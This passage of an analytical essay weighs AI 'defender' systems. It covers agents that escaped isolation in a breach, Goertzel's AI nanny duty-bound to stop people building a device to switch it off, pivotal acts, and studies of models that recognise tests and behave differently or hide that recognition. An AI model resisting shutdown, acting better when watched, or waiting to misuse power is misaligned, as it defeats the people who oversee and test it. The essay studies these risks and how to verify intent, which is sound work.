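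### The case for better locks

Many security specialists concluded from the breach that familiar precautions still matter. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the AI angle "doesn't change the fix", which is to isolate whatever runs untrusted code, give each account only the access it needs, and use short-lived credentials. IANS advises companies to strictly control what a test environment can reach on the internet. Dalton agreed with much of this, saying that the old precautions remain vital because agents are limited by the privileges they can obtain and the systems they can communicate with.

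On this view, nobody needed a new enforcer. OpenAI's agents shared a service connected to the internet, and after the July outage OpenAI let them use a fresh copy of it. Separate copies with no internet connection would have kept the agents from reaching one another or Hugging Face. The credentials the agents found exposed on the internet might have been useless if they had expired within a day.

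Access limits also avoid the problem of unverifiable intent, because they block an agent without anyone having to work out whether it means well. They cannot freeze the freight broker's server because she was mistaken for a thief. They can wrongly refuse access, but only at the owner's own boundary, where the owner has the best claim to decide.

But OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents, and they got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Hugging Face can't refuse files from strangers either, because its business is to accept them. Ordinary precautions therefore might not have prevented the breach, but they would have removed several of the steps it depended on, and each step removed would have left the agents with more to discover.

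Even good security measures need constant repair, and agents that search for unknown flaws make the repairs more urgent. The Defense Factory does that kind of work, so Dalton's call for automation and the specialists' call for better security are easier to reconcile than their slogans make them sound. A company can automate the search for flaws in its own systems without giving any software the power to act outside them.

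## Proposals for one AI that stops all dangerous AI

Better security protects only the company that installs it, not against a dangerous AI built elsewhere. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) calls a safety measure local if it makes one AI safe and global if it ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. Several of the best-known global proposals would have another AI watch everyone and stop anyone who came close to building something catastrophic. Such a defender would have far more power than a worm or a guardian agent, and no existing body could give it a mandate on behalf of everyone it would govern. The proposals date from 2011 to 2022 and mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Nobody had built such a system when the proposals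 were written.

### A nanny for two hundred years

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made the most openly paternal of these proposals. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argues that technology is letting smaller groups do more damage, that nobody can halt its advance, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. In the long run he wants a Singularity, a period in which machines much cleverer than people transform the world very quickly, but he doubts that anyone yet knows how to make it go well. He would therefore first build a less powerful machine to keep order while people work that out.

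He calls this machine mildly superhuman, although he puts it as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a large force of robots, along with factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its programmed goals would include:

- a strong inhibition against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
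- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water and housing
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- a strong inhibition against anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand
- openness to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its goals

The duty to prevent threatening technologies is the most worrying item. Suppose that in year 30 some engineers become convinced that the nanny has misunderstood its goal about disease and start building a device to switch it off. The device threatens the nanny's ability to carry out its goals, so the nanny has a duty to stop them. It is also instructed to listen to their complaint, but Goertzel concedes that it could misread that instruction too. He answers only "Oops" to an imagined critic who asks what would happen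 if someone found a fatal flaw shortly after the launch.

The rule about majorities offers some protection, but it doesn't protect minorities. If the nanny shut down a small country's research, that country could not expect most of humanity to object. The nanny would also have to predict what people would think of actions they hadn't heard about, and nobody could correct its prediction until it had acted.

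Goertzel says the idea irritates him and calls it odious, but he finds government odious too, and thinks people need it because of what they would do to one another without it. The comparison supports the need for protection better than it supports his way of providing it. People can vote a government out or, as Sparrow noted, overthrow it, whereas Goertzel's nanny would be cleverer than its subjects and in control of the robots. Even if it kept every promise, it would still be a master in Pettit's terms, though a kindly one.

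He says the nanny would be installed either by the most powerful governments, cooperating more closely than they do now, or by some party acting without asking anyone else. He argues that the builders would have reason not to add a secret override, because rivals who suspected one might capture and torture them for the password. His better suggestion is to develop the nanny through an open, international and democratic process.

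Goertzel also rejects the fear that the nanny would turn into a dictator, arguing that "power corrupts" describes human psychology and not intelligence in general. He is right that a machine need not become greedy, but a temporary guardian could still become permanent through a series of renewals that each seemed reasonable at the time. If the hard problems remain after the first 200 years, he suggests launching the nanny again for another couple of hundred. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold off the Singularity forever.

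Turchin and colleagues report a technical objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that making the nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. Goertzel finds it implausible that the nanny is the harder project, since an AI that keeps rewriting itself must keep its goals intact through every revision. He may well be right, but the nanny's designers would still have to get its goals right, and their mistakes would take effect everywhere.

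A weaker AI nanny would be easier to control. Turchin and colleagues describe one that is little more than a surveillance network enforcing a ban on self-improving AI, and another that relies on a huge store of knowledge instead of quick thinking. But an AI nanny simple enough to be safe may be unable to catch a clever opponent.

### One act that stops everyone else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a weak defender could not stop dangerous AI. Because computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, the leaders only delay this if they hold back, and if they build a weak and harmless AI, somebody else will build a strong one. He concludes that while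 only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it for a "pivotal act", a single drastic action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI, by sending tiny machines to hunt them down. He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be, because the acts he thinks might work are too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss.

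Yudkowsky argues that no pivotal act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. If people could stop every dangerous project by ordinary means, he reasons, they could do so now without AGI. An AI that could stop them when people can't, against determined opponents, must be able to do terrible things. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core that melts down unless its design actively prevents it. So on his account the defender would have to be capable of killing everybody, and its builders would have to make sure, on their first serious attempt, that it didn't.

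He thinks they are not on course to succeed, even by a very low standard. He would accept a system that could do the job with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he believes everyone will die otherwise. Given that belief, accepting the risk makes sense. But people who don't share it would face the same risk without having been asked.

The strongest step in his argument is that restraint by careful developers doesn't stop careless ones. The step from there to a pivotal act by a developer is weaker, partly because chip production is easier to control than he suggests. Turchin and colleagues counted around 200 chip factories worldwide. Closing them would still require a global authority and would leave existing chips in place, but governments can find and inspect factories without superhuman AI.

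### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

Andrew Critch, another AI-safety researcher, objects that a group would do harm just by intending such an act. His *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) asks the reader to imagine running an organisation that plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force. Force here includes hacking rivals and destroying their data, sending small robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with campaigns against them, and making threats.

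The organisation first has to hire staff who are willing to take, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and they will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with anyone outside. Other institutions will notice and keep their distance. As the organisation grows, its members will know one another less well, and a new employee who voices an ordinary doubt may look like a potential traitor. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a sequel from the same year, Critch imagines being the chief executive, having hired people prepared to violate others' boundaries for the greater good. One of them may conclude that the greater good requires leaving with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and using it against the company.

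If the team gets a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves or shut it down. That pressure will make it harder to judge well whether an untested system is safe.

The worst effects occur outside the organisation. Staff leave for other companies and talk, so rivals learn that the organisation means to destroy their work. Since whoever finishes first will decide everyone's future, each rival has a stronger reason to hurry and to spend less time on safety. Some may also fear for their lives, because an attack on their hardware could go wrong and kill them. Critch concludes that the plan makes everyone more desperate and so increases the danger it was supposed to remove.

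States would react the same way, but with larger weapons. Turchin and colleagues point out that if the first such AI appears in the United States, it would have to stop one in China, which could be an act of war. A government that learned of the plan might launch a nuclear strike to prevent it. This is an extreme form of the cybersecurity dilemma, except that the rival would not be mistaking defense for attack, because the plan is to attack.

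Critch also argues that the danger of AGI doesn't imply that its first developer must use it to stop other projects. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of those projects will probably cause it if the world lets them continue. But he says the developer will probably create other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

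He accepts force in some cases and thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he doesn't want an AGI developer to hold them, because he wants to keep building AGI separate from preparing to destroy competitors' hardware. The problem is similar to the one in Lazar's example of Apple and Google, which may have made a good decision that wasn't theirs to make.

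### "Humanity should do X" is not a plan

The main reply is that somebody will eventually build the catastrophic system if nobody forcibly prevents it. One commenter on Critch's essay wrote that people who favour pivotal acts doubt that evidence would persuade the United Nations or anyone else to act, and that this doubt isn't a fallacy. Telling them that it's the UN's job, the commenter argued, doesn't help if the UN can't be made to care. The commenter still agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action is harmful.

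In the sequel, Critch tries to answer this with a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a distributed network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. One company could impose this on the world, but several states and companies could also build it piece by piece, each in its own territory.

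Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the proposal sounds less frightening than his only because it is vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any such scheme is. His point is fair, because a treaty organisation that can destroy any computer is also a dominant defender, and having many countries build it doesn't by itself limit what it can do once it is complete. Letting each country control the emitters on its own soil does help, because then no single owner can use them all.

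Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made a different objection. He distinguished causing less harm oneself from reducing the harm that happens overall. When the American drug regulator held up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, committees and checks may keep a careful AGI project from hurting anyone while a careless one overtakes it. He added that even someone who sees only a 10 percent chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should not make the subject shameful to discuss, because then nobody will have thought it through if one is needed.

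Bensinger is right about discussing pivotal acts, but Critch's best arguments are about companies preparing to carry them out. Philosophers and officials can debate pivotal acts in public without causing much alarm, but it is alarming when a company with the machines to attempt one hires people for it. One could accept everything Bensinger says about candour and still want AGI developers to promise never to attempt a pivotal act.

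Another commenter thought that the developers' attitude would hardly matter, because an AGI that shared their values would persuade them to drop a bad plan or adopt a good one. This assumes that the AGI shares their values and that the developers can tell whether it does. It also overlooks their rivals, who will respond to the plan years before there is an AGI to consult.

The remaining disagreement is about how likely governments are to act on evidence. If they almost never would, Critch's alternative fails, but that doesn't prove that building one AI to stop all dangerous AI would work. His warning about fear and racing still holds, so both paths look bad.

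Turchin and colleagues also describe a global net of AIs that would work like an immune system, with no central controller. Together, the many AIs in the net would be much more intelligent than any rogue, so they could act as police and keep any single AI from growing without limit. This is appealing because no member would be strong enough to rule. But the members must disagree with a rogue for the right reasons, and the near-identical agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face are a discouraging precedent. A net would need members with different makers, training and owners, and those owners would have to let each member act against the others.

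### Acting on a one-in-a-million suspicion

Whatever its design, a defender against catastrophe has a reason to act on very little evidence. Suppose it is watching an AI project and has to decide whether to shut it down. Let p be the probability that the project would cause a catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of shutting down a harmless project. If the defender acts, it loses something only when the project was harmless, so its expected loss is

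(1 − p) × c

If it waits, it loses something only when the threat was real, and its expected loss is

p × L

Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

p > c / (c + L)

If a wrongful shutdown costs $1 million and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, L is a million times c. The threshold is then 1/1,000,001, or about one in a million. The defender would leave a project alone only if it was about 99.9999 percent certain that the project was harmless.

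Hardly any project could do that. Companies test software for much less serious faults and still miss them, and the defender's own estimate could easily be off by more than one in a million. Since a tiny amount of doubt would be enough for a shutdown, a competitor could trigger one by planting a suspicious file. The threshold also falls as the imagined loss, L, grows. Counting the loss of all future generations may make L so large that almost any suspicion justifies a shutdown.

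A defender whose only goal is to prevent the catastrophe would end up coercing a great many people who had attacked nobody, even if it had no malice and weighed the harms correctly. This drift would come from the goal itself, even if the goal were never corrupted.

Several things weaken the result, most obviously that wrongful shutdowns add up. If the defender shuts down a million projects that each have a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic, it expects to prevent one catastrophe and wrong 999,999 owners. At $1 million each, the wrongful shutdowns cost about $1 trillion, so the defender breaks even, as the formula implies. But the cost of each shutdown rises as shutdowns accumulate. Patients can go to another hospital if the defender shuts down one hospital's booking system, but they have nowhere to go if it shuts down every hospital's. As c rises, the threshold rises too.

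Shutdowns also provoke resistance. Owners may hide their projects, attack the defender or persuade their governments to retaliate. Let q be the probability that one shutdown sets off a catastrophe as bad as the one the defender fears. The condition becomes

p > (c + q × L) / (c + L)

If q is one in a thousand, the threshold rises from about one in a million to about one in a thousand. The defender can't ignore even a small chance of provoking a war, because the same enormous L that makes it act on weak suspicion also multiplies that chance.

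The defender may also leave out harm to others. Suppose it counts the price of the computers it disables but not the patients who miss treatment, and the true harm is a thousand times what it assumed. The correct threshold is then about one in a thousand, and the defender has been using one a thousand times too low. A shutdown also saves much less than L if another developer builds the same thing six months later, as Yudkowsky expects.

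Most importantly, the calculation allows only two choices. Suppose the defender could instead inspect a project for $10,000, with a 1 percent chance of missing a real threat and no false alarms. For a one-in-a-million suspicion, the expected losses are:

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Shut the project down | about $1,000,000 |
| Wait | $1,000,000 |
| Inspect first | $20,000 |

The last figure is the $10,000 inspection plus another $10,000 for threats the inspection might miss. With these numbers, shutting a project down without inspecting it is best only when the suspicion exceeds about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original threshold. This is a good argument for inspections when there is time for them, but inspecting also beats waiting whenever the suspicion exceeds about one in a hundred million. A defender that followed these calculations would shut down fewer projects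 but inspect nearly all of them, which is why Goertzel's nanny would need to surveil the whole world.

A few engineers who commented on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* raised a similar worry when they considered how to build the immune system. One pointed out that the kind of pulse emitter Critch had in mind would probably need an explosive charge, so every false positive would mean firing a missile, possibly into another country. He wanted a person to review each alert first, but warned that an attacker could then choose the target by forging a convincing alert.

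Another set out the designer's options. A crude detector that acts quickly shuts down practically all computers, while a rogue AI can get past one that acts slowly. Precise detection would be better, but somebody must keep updating the detector because rogue AIs will keep changing. Whoever hacks or bribes that person controls the system. Hajime's author had the same sort of power over the devices his worm had entered, but whoever controlled this system would have it over every computer on Earth.

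By this threshold, the defender should shut itself down, because an AI powerful enough to police the world surely has more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Its supporters can answer that the harm from switching it off would far exceed c, because the world would lose its protection. This answer holds if the defender removes more risk than it adds. But any developer it shuts down could make the same claim about its own AI, and outsiders would need some way to judge between them.

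### Nozick's protection agency

Robert Nozick offers perhaps the best argument that a dominant defender may overrule other people's judgement without their consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he tries to show how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights:

1. People without a government may enforce their own rights, and they hire protection agencies to do it for them.
2. The agencies fight, divide up territory or agree on arbitration, until one of them dominates a region.
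3. A few independents refuse to join. They still punish people who they believe have wronged them, sometimes by poor methods of deciding who is guilty.
4. Nobody may punish a person without first taking proper care to establish guilt. The agency may therefore forbid independents to use methods on its clients that it judges unreliable or unfair.
5. The ban leaves the independents less able to protect themselves, so the agency must compensate them for that disadvantage. The cheapest way is usually to protect them as well, at least against its own clients.

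The agency ends up with something close to a state's monopoly on force, but Nozick insists that it has no special right to that monopoly. In his view, everyone may resist an unreliable procedure, and the agency is the only one strong enough to do so for all its clients.

This applies surprisingly well to a defender that stops other defenders. Suppose a dominant defender forbids Welchia's author to release another worm. He thinks he is helping, but his way of choosing which machines to enter and what to do there has already stopped other people's work. The defender may protect its clients from that method, but if the ban leaves his own computer exposed to Blaster, the defender owes him protection from it.

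Nozick's principle of compensation also covers risky activities. He thinks society may forbid a person with epilepsy to drive, even though that person might never have had an accident, as long as it compensates them for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. By analogy, a defender could forbid a company to train a dangerous AI and compensate the company, perhaps with access to a safer one. Goertzel's nanny would offer much more, including an end to disease. Nozick was reluctant to forbid an act that is harmless unless someone later decides to do wrong, but the company couldn't object on those grounds, because its AI might cause a catastrophe without anyone making such a decision.

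The analogy fails first because the agency got its power from customers who chose it and handed it rights they already had. A laboratory that wins a race to AGI has no clients in this sense, and a defender that its makers installed without asking anyone has none at all. Nozick does allow people to help a victim, so one might argue that anyone may defend everyone's right not to be killed by somebody else's AI. But in his account, an agency acts for people who have authorised it to.

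The deeper failure concerns reliability. Nozick allows the agency to forbid other people's procedures because they are unreliable, but he holds it to the same standard. He thinks a person facing punishment has a right to be shown, by publicly available information, that the procedure is reliable and fair, and may resist if this isn't shown. So if outsiders can't check how a dominant defender picks its targets, then under his theory it has no right to overrule them, and they may defend themselves against it.

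Suppose two laboratories each have a powerful defender, and each sincerely believes that the other's is unsafe. Neither can show outsiders how its own defender works, because the system is too complicated or an attacker could use the information. Under Nozick's rule, each may try to stop the other, so both sides in the race Critch warned about would have a justification. His argument doesn't settle which should prevail until somebody establishes which defender is reliable. If nobody can, the stronger one will win.

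Compensation makes a justified ban fair to the people it harms, but it can't justify a ban imposed through a bad procedure. It also requires the defender to admit whom it has harmed. Under the one-in-a-million rule, nearly all the projects the defender shut down would have been harmless, but none of their owners could prove what their project would have done.

The argument could still justify a narrower defender. If it sent only a stop command for known malware, outsiders could test the command on their own machines, as the FBI did with PlugX. They could then check the defender's procedure in the way Nozick requires, but it would no longer be the all-purpose guardian that the proposals describe.

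### Police for AIs only

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought that defending against a dangerous AI would be fairly easy. He explained why in a Facebook discussion in September 2019, which Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* reproduces. (His laboratory is the one that Yudkowsky later used as his standing example of who would destroy the world.)

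LeCun argued that if a superintelligent AI ever threatened people, they could build a second AI whose only purpose was to disable it. He said that with similar computing power the second machine would win every time, because specialised machines always beat general ones. It wouldn't need to be as clever, since a virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. When Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, summarised this as a plan for military robots, LeCun objected that the defenders would be more like police, and that their "jurisdiction" would be "strictly AI systems, not humans".

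The claim about specialised machines is less helpful than it looks. Disabling a known AI on a known server may be a narrow task, but finding one hidden among millions of ordinary programs, and telling it from a harmless one, requires a broad understanding of software and of what its owners are trying to do. The assumption of "similar computing resources" may not hold if the rogue AI has had a month's head start at stealing them. A virus is also an awkward model for an AI that polices others, because it succeeds by spreading, regardless of what else it damages.

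The neuroscientist Tony Zador made a related suggestion, well-armed "protector robots", which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called terrifying. Bengio understood him to mean that the protectors might make things worse, because they would be armed and could also have the wrong goals. LeCun answered that designers would build in safeguards, as carmakers include brakes, and that people can modify a machine's goals directly, which they can't do with a child or a company. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this showed a competent company had given a powerful system the wrong goal and noticed only afterwards.

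The reply is good, although Facebook did fix the goal, which supports LeCun's view that people correct such mistakes. But owners may be unable to correct a defender that can disable anything it classifies as a threat, including the systems they would use to correct it.

Restricting an AI police force to acting against other AIs would usefully stop it from arresting or injuring anyone directly. Its actions could still affect people, because every AI runs on somebody's hardware, usually for somebody's purpose. The port, too, acted only against software when it froze the freight broker's server. Disabling a hospital's diagnostic system would be within the police force's jurisdiction even though it would affect patients.

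The restriction works best when a rogue AI has copied itself onto machines whose owners don't want it there. Removing it serves the owners, much as the FBI's deletion of PlugX did, though a careless removal could wipe their files. The restriction works much less well when the AI is doing what its owner asked. A police force that stops a company's trading agent has overruled the company, whatever jurisdiction its charter gives it. And if a criminal has told an agent to break into a bank, police who disable the agent are acting against the criminal.

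American law already has something similar in civil forfeiture, under which the government sues a piece of property instead of its owner. In *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins*, the court formally had jurisdiction over the fins, but the company that owned them came to court to get them back. In 2008 an appeals court decided in the company's favour, partly because the company had not had fair warning that the law applied to its ship. Police with jurisdiction over AIs would need to give the owners at least notice, a hearing and a chance to get the system running again.

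LeCun also said in 2019 that until someone had a hint of a design for autonomous AI, the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels. Bengio thought it wasn't too early to start. He added that no person, company or AI should have too much power, a concern that applies to defensive AIs as much as to the AIs they are meant to stop.

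## What outsiders can and cannot verify about a defender's intent

Nozick would let a dominant defender overrule other people only if it could show them, with public information, that its procedure was reliable. Suppose the port's managers try to show this to the freight broker after her complaint. They offer her proof of which software their defender runs, a signed log of everything it did last year, and a report from a laboratory that tested it. She would still want to know what the defender aims at, because the managers could offer the same three documents for one that secretly favoured the port's own booking business.

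Each document answers a different question, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Cryptography can largely establish which software is running. It is harder for an outsider to find out what the software did, harder still to find out how it behaves under test, and hardest to find out what its goals are.

### Proof of which software is running

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, designed a version of attestation, the cryptographic proof of what a system is running, for AI agents that deal with other organisations' agents. If the port's defender used it when asking the cloud company to freeze a server, it would work like this:

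1. Beforehand, the port signs a statement of the model, tools and standing instructions it has approved for its defender. The instructions appear only as a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single word, so the port can keep the text secret.
2. With each request, the computer that runs the defender sends a signed report of what it is running at that moment.
3. The cloud company compares the report with the statement and refuses the request if they differ.

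Nguyen and Husain tested their checks in a simulation, with about 75 trials of each attack spread over five AI models. When an attacker swapped an agent's model for another, attestation raised the share of attacks stopped from zero to 100 percent. The substitute had done the agent's job, so its behaviour didn't reveal the swap. When an attacker rewrote an agent's standing instructions, the models refused to comply in 27 percent of trials, and attestation raised the share stopped to 100 percent. Together with checks on identity, certificates and permissions, attestation raised the share of all attacks stopped from 43 to 84 percent (from 40 to 80 percent for the 11 attacks run under every setting). Honest tasks succeeded about as often as before. All the checks on a request took less than a fifth of a millisecond, so a defender's owner can't justify leaving them out by saying they are too slow.

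The simulation ran inside a single program, where nobody had a reason to lie about what was running. In real use, the port's own computer would produce the report, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their design can't detect a false report from a compromised host. A security chip that measures the software itself and signs the result with a key the port can't reach would make false reports much harder to produce, but Nguyen and Husain have not built that part.

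Even an accurate report proves only that the port is running what it approved. If its managers had approved instructions to treat their own booking agents leniently, the defender would still pass. The broker would not learn much more from a full copy of the model, because nobody can yet predict a large model's behaviour by inspecting its billions of parameters.

Attestation is still useful because it lets the broker check that the other evidence applies to the software the port is running. If a laboratory examined one version in March and the port replaced it in April, the laboratory's report doesn't cover the new version. Hajime's signatures were useful and limited in a similar way, since they could show that messages came from whoever controlled the worm, but not that the messages were true.

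### What a signed log leaves open

Suppose the port writes in its log that the defender froze the broker's server because the server was attacking other machines. The port's signature shows that the port wrote the entry and that nobody else has changed it since, but not that the server attacked anything.

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, studied this problem in computer networks where each of several AI agents can see and control only its own routers. An agent may change its own router correctly while the change fails to take effect elsewhere. They replayed 45 recorded operations, of which 32 achieved what the operator wanted. A method that used only the agents' commands and the immediate responses could confirm none of those 32 successes. Their own system, EvidenceNet, checked the routers' state after the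 changes and judged all 45 operations correctly. By the same reasoning, a log showing that a defender sent a block command and a machine accepted it doesn't establish that an attack stopped.

EvidenceNet also checks where each piece of evidence came from and whether it is still current. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 27 sets of evidence that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record or were out of date. It rejected all 27, while a checker that considered only the content accepted them all. So good record-keeping can prevent a lot of confusion and some fraud. But the system assumes that routers' reports are truthful, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. They note that signatures can identify who issued a report and reveal later changes, but can't show that the report was truthful when issued.

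The log may also be incomplete. In Nguyen and Husain's design, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. Deleting the most recent entries doesn't break it, because the log doesn't record how many entries it should have. Someone who holds the signing key could also write an entirely false log, and at the port the managers would hold the key. They could remove much of this doubt by sending the latest hash to an outside witness every minute, which would at least establish what the port claimed at the time. To check whether the claim was true, the broker would need evidence from somebody else, such as the cloud company's own traffic records.

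### When a clean record is evidence

Suppose the defender's log is complete and true, and it contains nothing objectionable. How much this should reassure an outsider depends on what she thinks an ill-meaning defender would have done over the same period. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Let b be her starting confidence that the defender is benign, v the chance that an ill-meaning one would visibly misbehave in any single action, and n the number of clean actions she has seen. For simplicity, assume that a benign defender never visibly misbehaves and that the actions are independent. Then

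confidence after n clean actions = b / (b + (1 − b) × (1 − v)^n)

Say she starts at 90 percent and thinks an ill-meaning defender would misbehave visibly in 1 percent of its actions. It would then have less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 500 actions without a blemish, since 0.99^500 is about 0.0066. Her confidence rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0066) ≈ 99.9%

Now say an ill-meaning defender would wait for a better moment, perhaps until every port on the coast depended on it. It would behave perfectly in all 500 actions, so v is zero, and her confidence is

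0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 1) = 90%

She has learned nothing about its intent, and another 500,000 clean actions wouldn't change that. If she thinks ill-meaning defenders are equally likely to be impatient or patient, a clean record rules out only the impatient ones. Her confidence that it means well then can't rise above 0.9 / 0.95, or about 94.7 percent, however long the record gets.

The value of v also depends on what she can see. An ill-meaning defender that occasionally froze a rival's server could pass each freeze off as a false positive. If only one in 10,000 of such a defender's actions were visibly wrong, 500 clean actions would raise her confidence that the defender means well from 90 to 90.4 percent, and she would need about 50,000 to reach 99.9 percent.

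Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the general version of this argument for AI models that can tell when someone is testing them. If two models with different aims would produce each test result with the same probability, an examiner cannot tell from the results which one is being tested. The examiner can conclude only that the model belongs to the group that would pass. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to show that such a case is easy to create. The model complied perfectly when the prompt made clear that it was a test, but less reliably when the prompt only hinted at this. Santos-Grueiro still considers tests useful for finding particular faults and showing how a model behaves under the conditions tested.

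If a defender is waiting for a chance to misuse its power, a tester can try to catch it by staging one. For example, the laboratory could leave it a fake administrator password for every ship in the harbour and let it think nobody was watching. If the defender can't tell traps from real opportunities, it must either fall for some traps or pass up real opportunities too, and either result would be useful to the port's customers.

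Recent models can often tell when they are being tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), in 57 to 84 percent of test cases, six OpenAI models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test. They wrote the same in roughly 5 to 24 percent of comparable real cases. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models directly, and the newest model in each commercial family was the best at separating tests from real use.

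What a model believes about a test can make it behave better or worse than it would in real work. The OpenAI models did worse in the test than in real work, partly because many of them guessed wrongly what the test was measuring. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found the opposite effect in a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

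### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, so an examiner with such tools would not have to rely on what the model does or writes. Written reasoning has become a poor guide to at least one thing, whether the model thinks it is being tested. When Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 after each interaction whether it had been a test, the model identified tests in 45.5 percent of cases, up from 12.5 percent for its predecessor. But it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11 percent.

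In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) checked whether interpretability tools could detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. They trained a model to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then applied three families of tools to the model's internal activity before the symbol appeared, and used the symbol to check the results. The best tool in each family could typically tell a prompt the model had classified as a test from one it hadn't in 63 to 72 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On one of the four sets of prompts, all three did little better than guessing.

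This was one model with one training recipe, and other results are more encouraging. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models it examined, simple classifiers could use internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. But that is an easier task, because a model may process two kinds of prompt differently without concluding that either is a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when tested, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An examiner could make a similar adjustment to a defender. If its conduct got worse, that would be strong evidence against it, while no change would be mildly reassuring, provided the adjustment had worked.

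All these studies look for recognition of a test, which is far simpler than an aim. Nobody can yet identify the activity in a large model that amounts to wanting to protect hospitals or wanting to control them. The examiner also needs access to the model's internals, which the broker lacks and the port may lack too if it rents the model from an AI company. And a defender that faithfully follows instructions has, in practice, whatever aims its managers give it, so studying the software can't show what the port's managers will tell it to do next year.

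### Deciding without knowing the aim

The broker and the cloud company still have to decide whether to accept the defender's power to freeze servers. Let p be the probability that it means well, B the benefit of the power if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't. Granting the power is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

L / B < p / (1 − p)

At 90 percent confidence, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1, so the loss may be at most nine times the benefit. (The all-purpose guardian of the previous section used similar arithmetic to decide whom to shut down. Here the people it would police apply it to the defender.)

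A misleading record can greatly distort the result of this formula. If the broker took the 500 clean actions at face value, her 99.9 percent confidence would justify risking a loss of about 1,370 times the benefit. If the defender might be waiting for a better moment to misbehave, the right limit could still be nine times the benefit.

Suppose that letting a port's defender freeze any server would prevent $20,000 of theft a month, but a malicious defender could use that power to do $2 million of damage before anyone stopped it. If the port is 90 percent confident that the defender means well, the expected benefit is 0.9 × $20,000 = $18,000 and the expected loss is 0.1 × $2 million = $200,000, so the defender shouldn't have the power. Verification alone could justify granting it only by raising that confidence above 99 percent, and no available test can do that for a patient defender.

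Now suppose the cloud company accepts no more than five freezes at a time and lifts each one after an hour unless a person confirms it. The possible damage falls to $50,000. Some thieves get away, so the benefit falls to $15,000. The expected benefit is now $13,500 and the expected loss is $5,000, so the power is worth granting even though outsiders can't verify the defender's intent any better than before.

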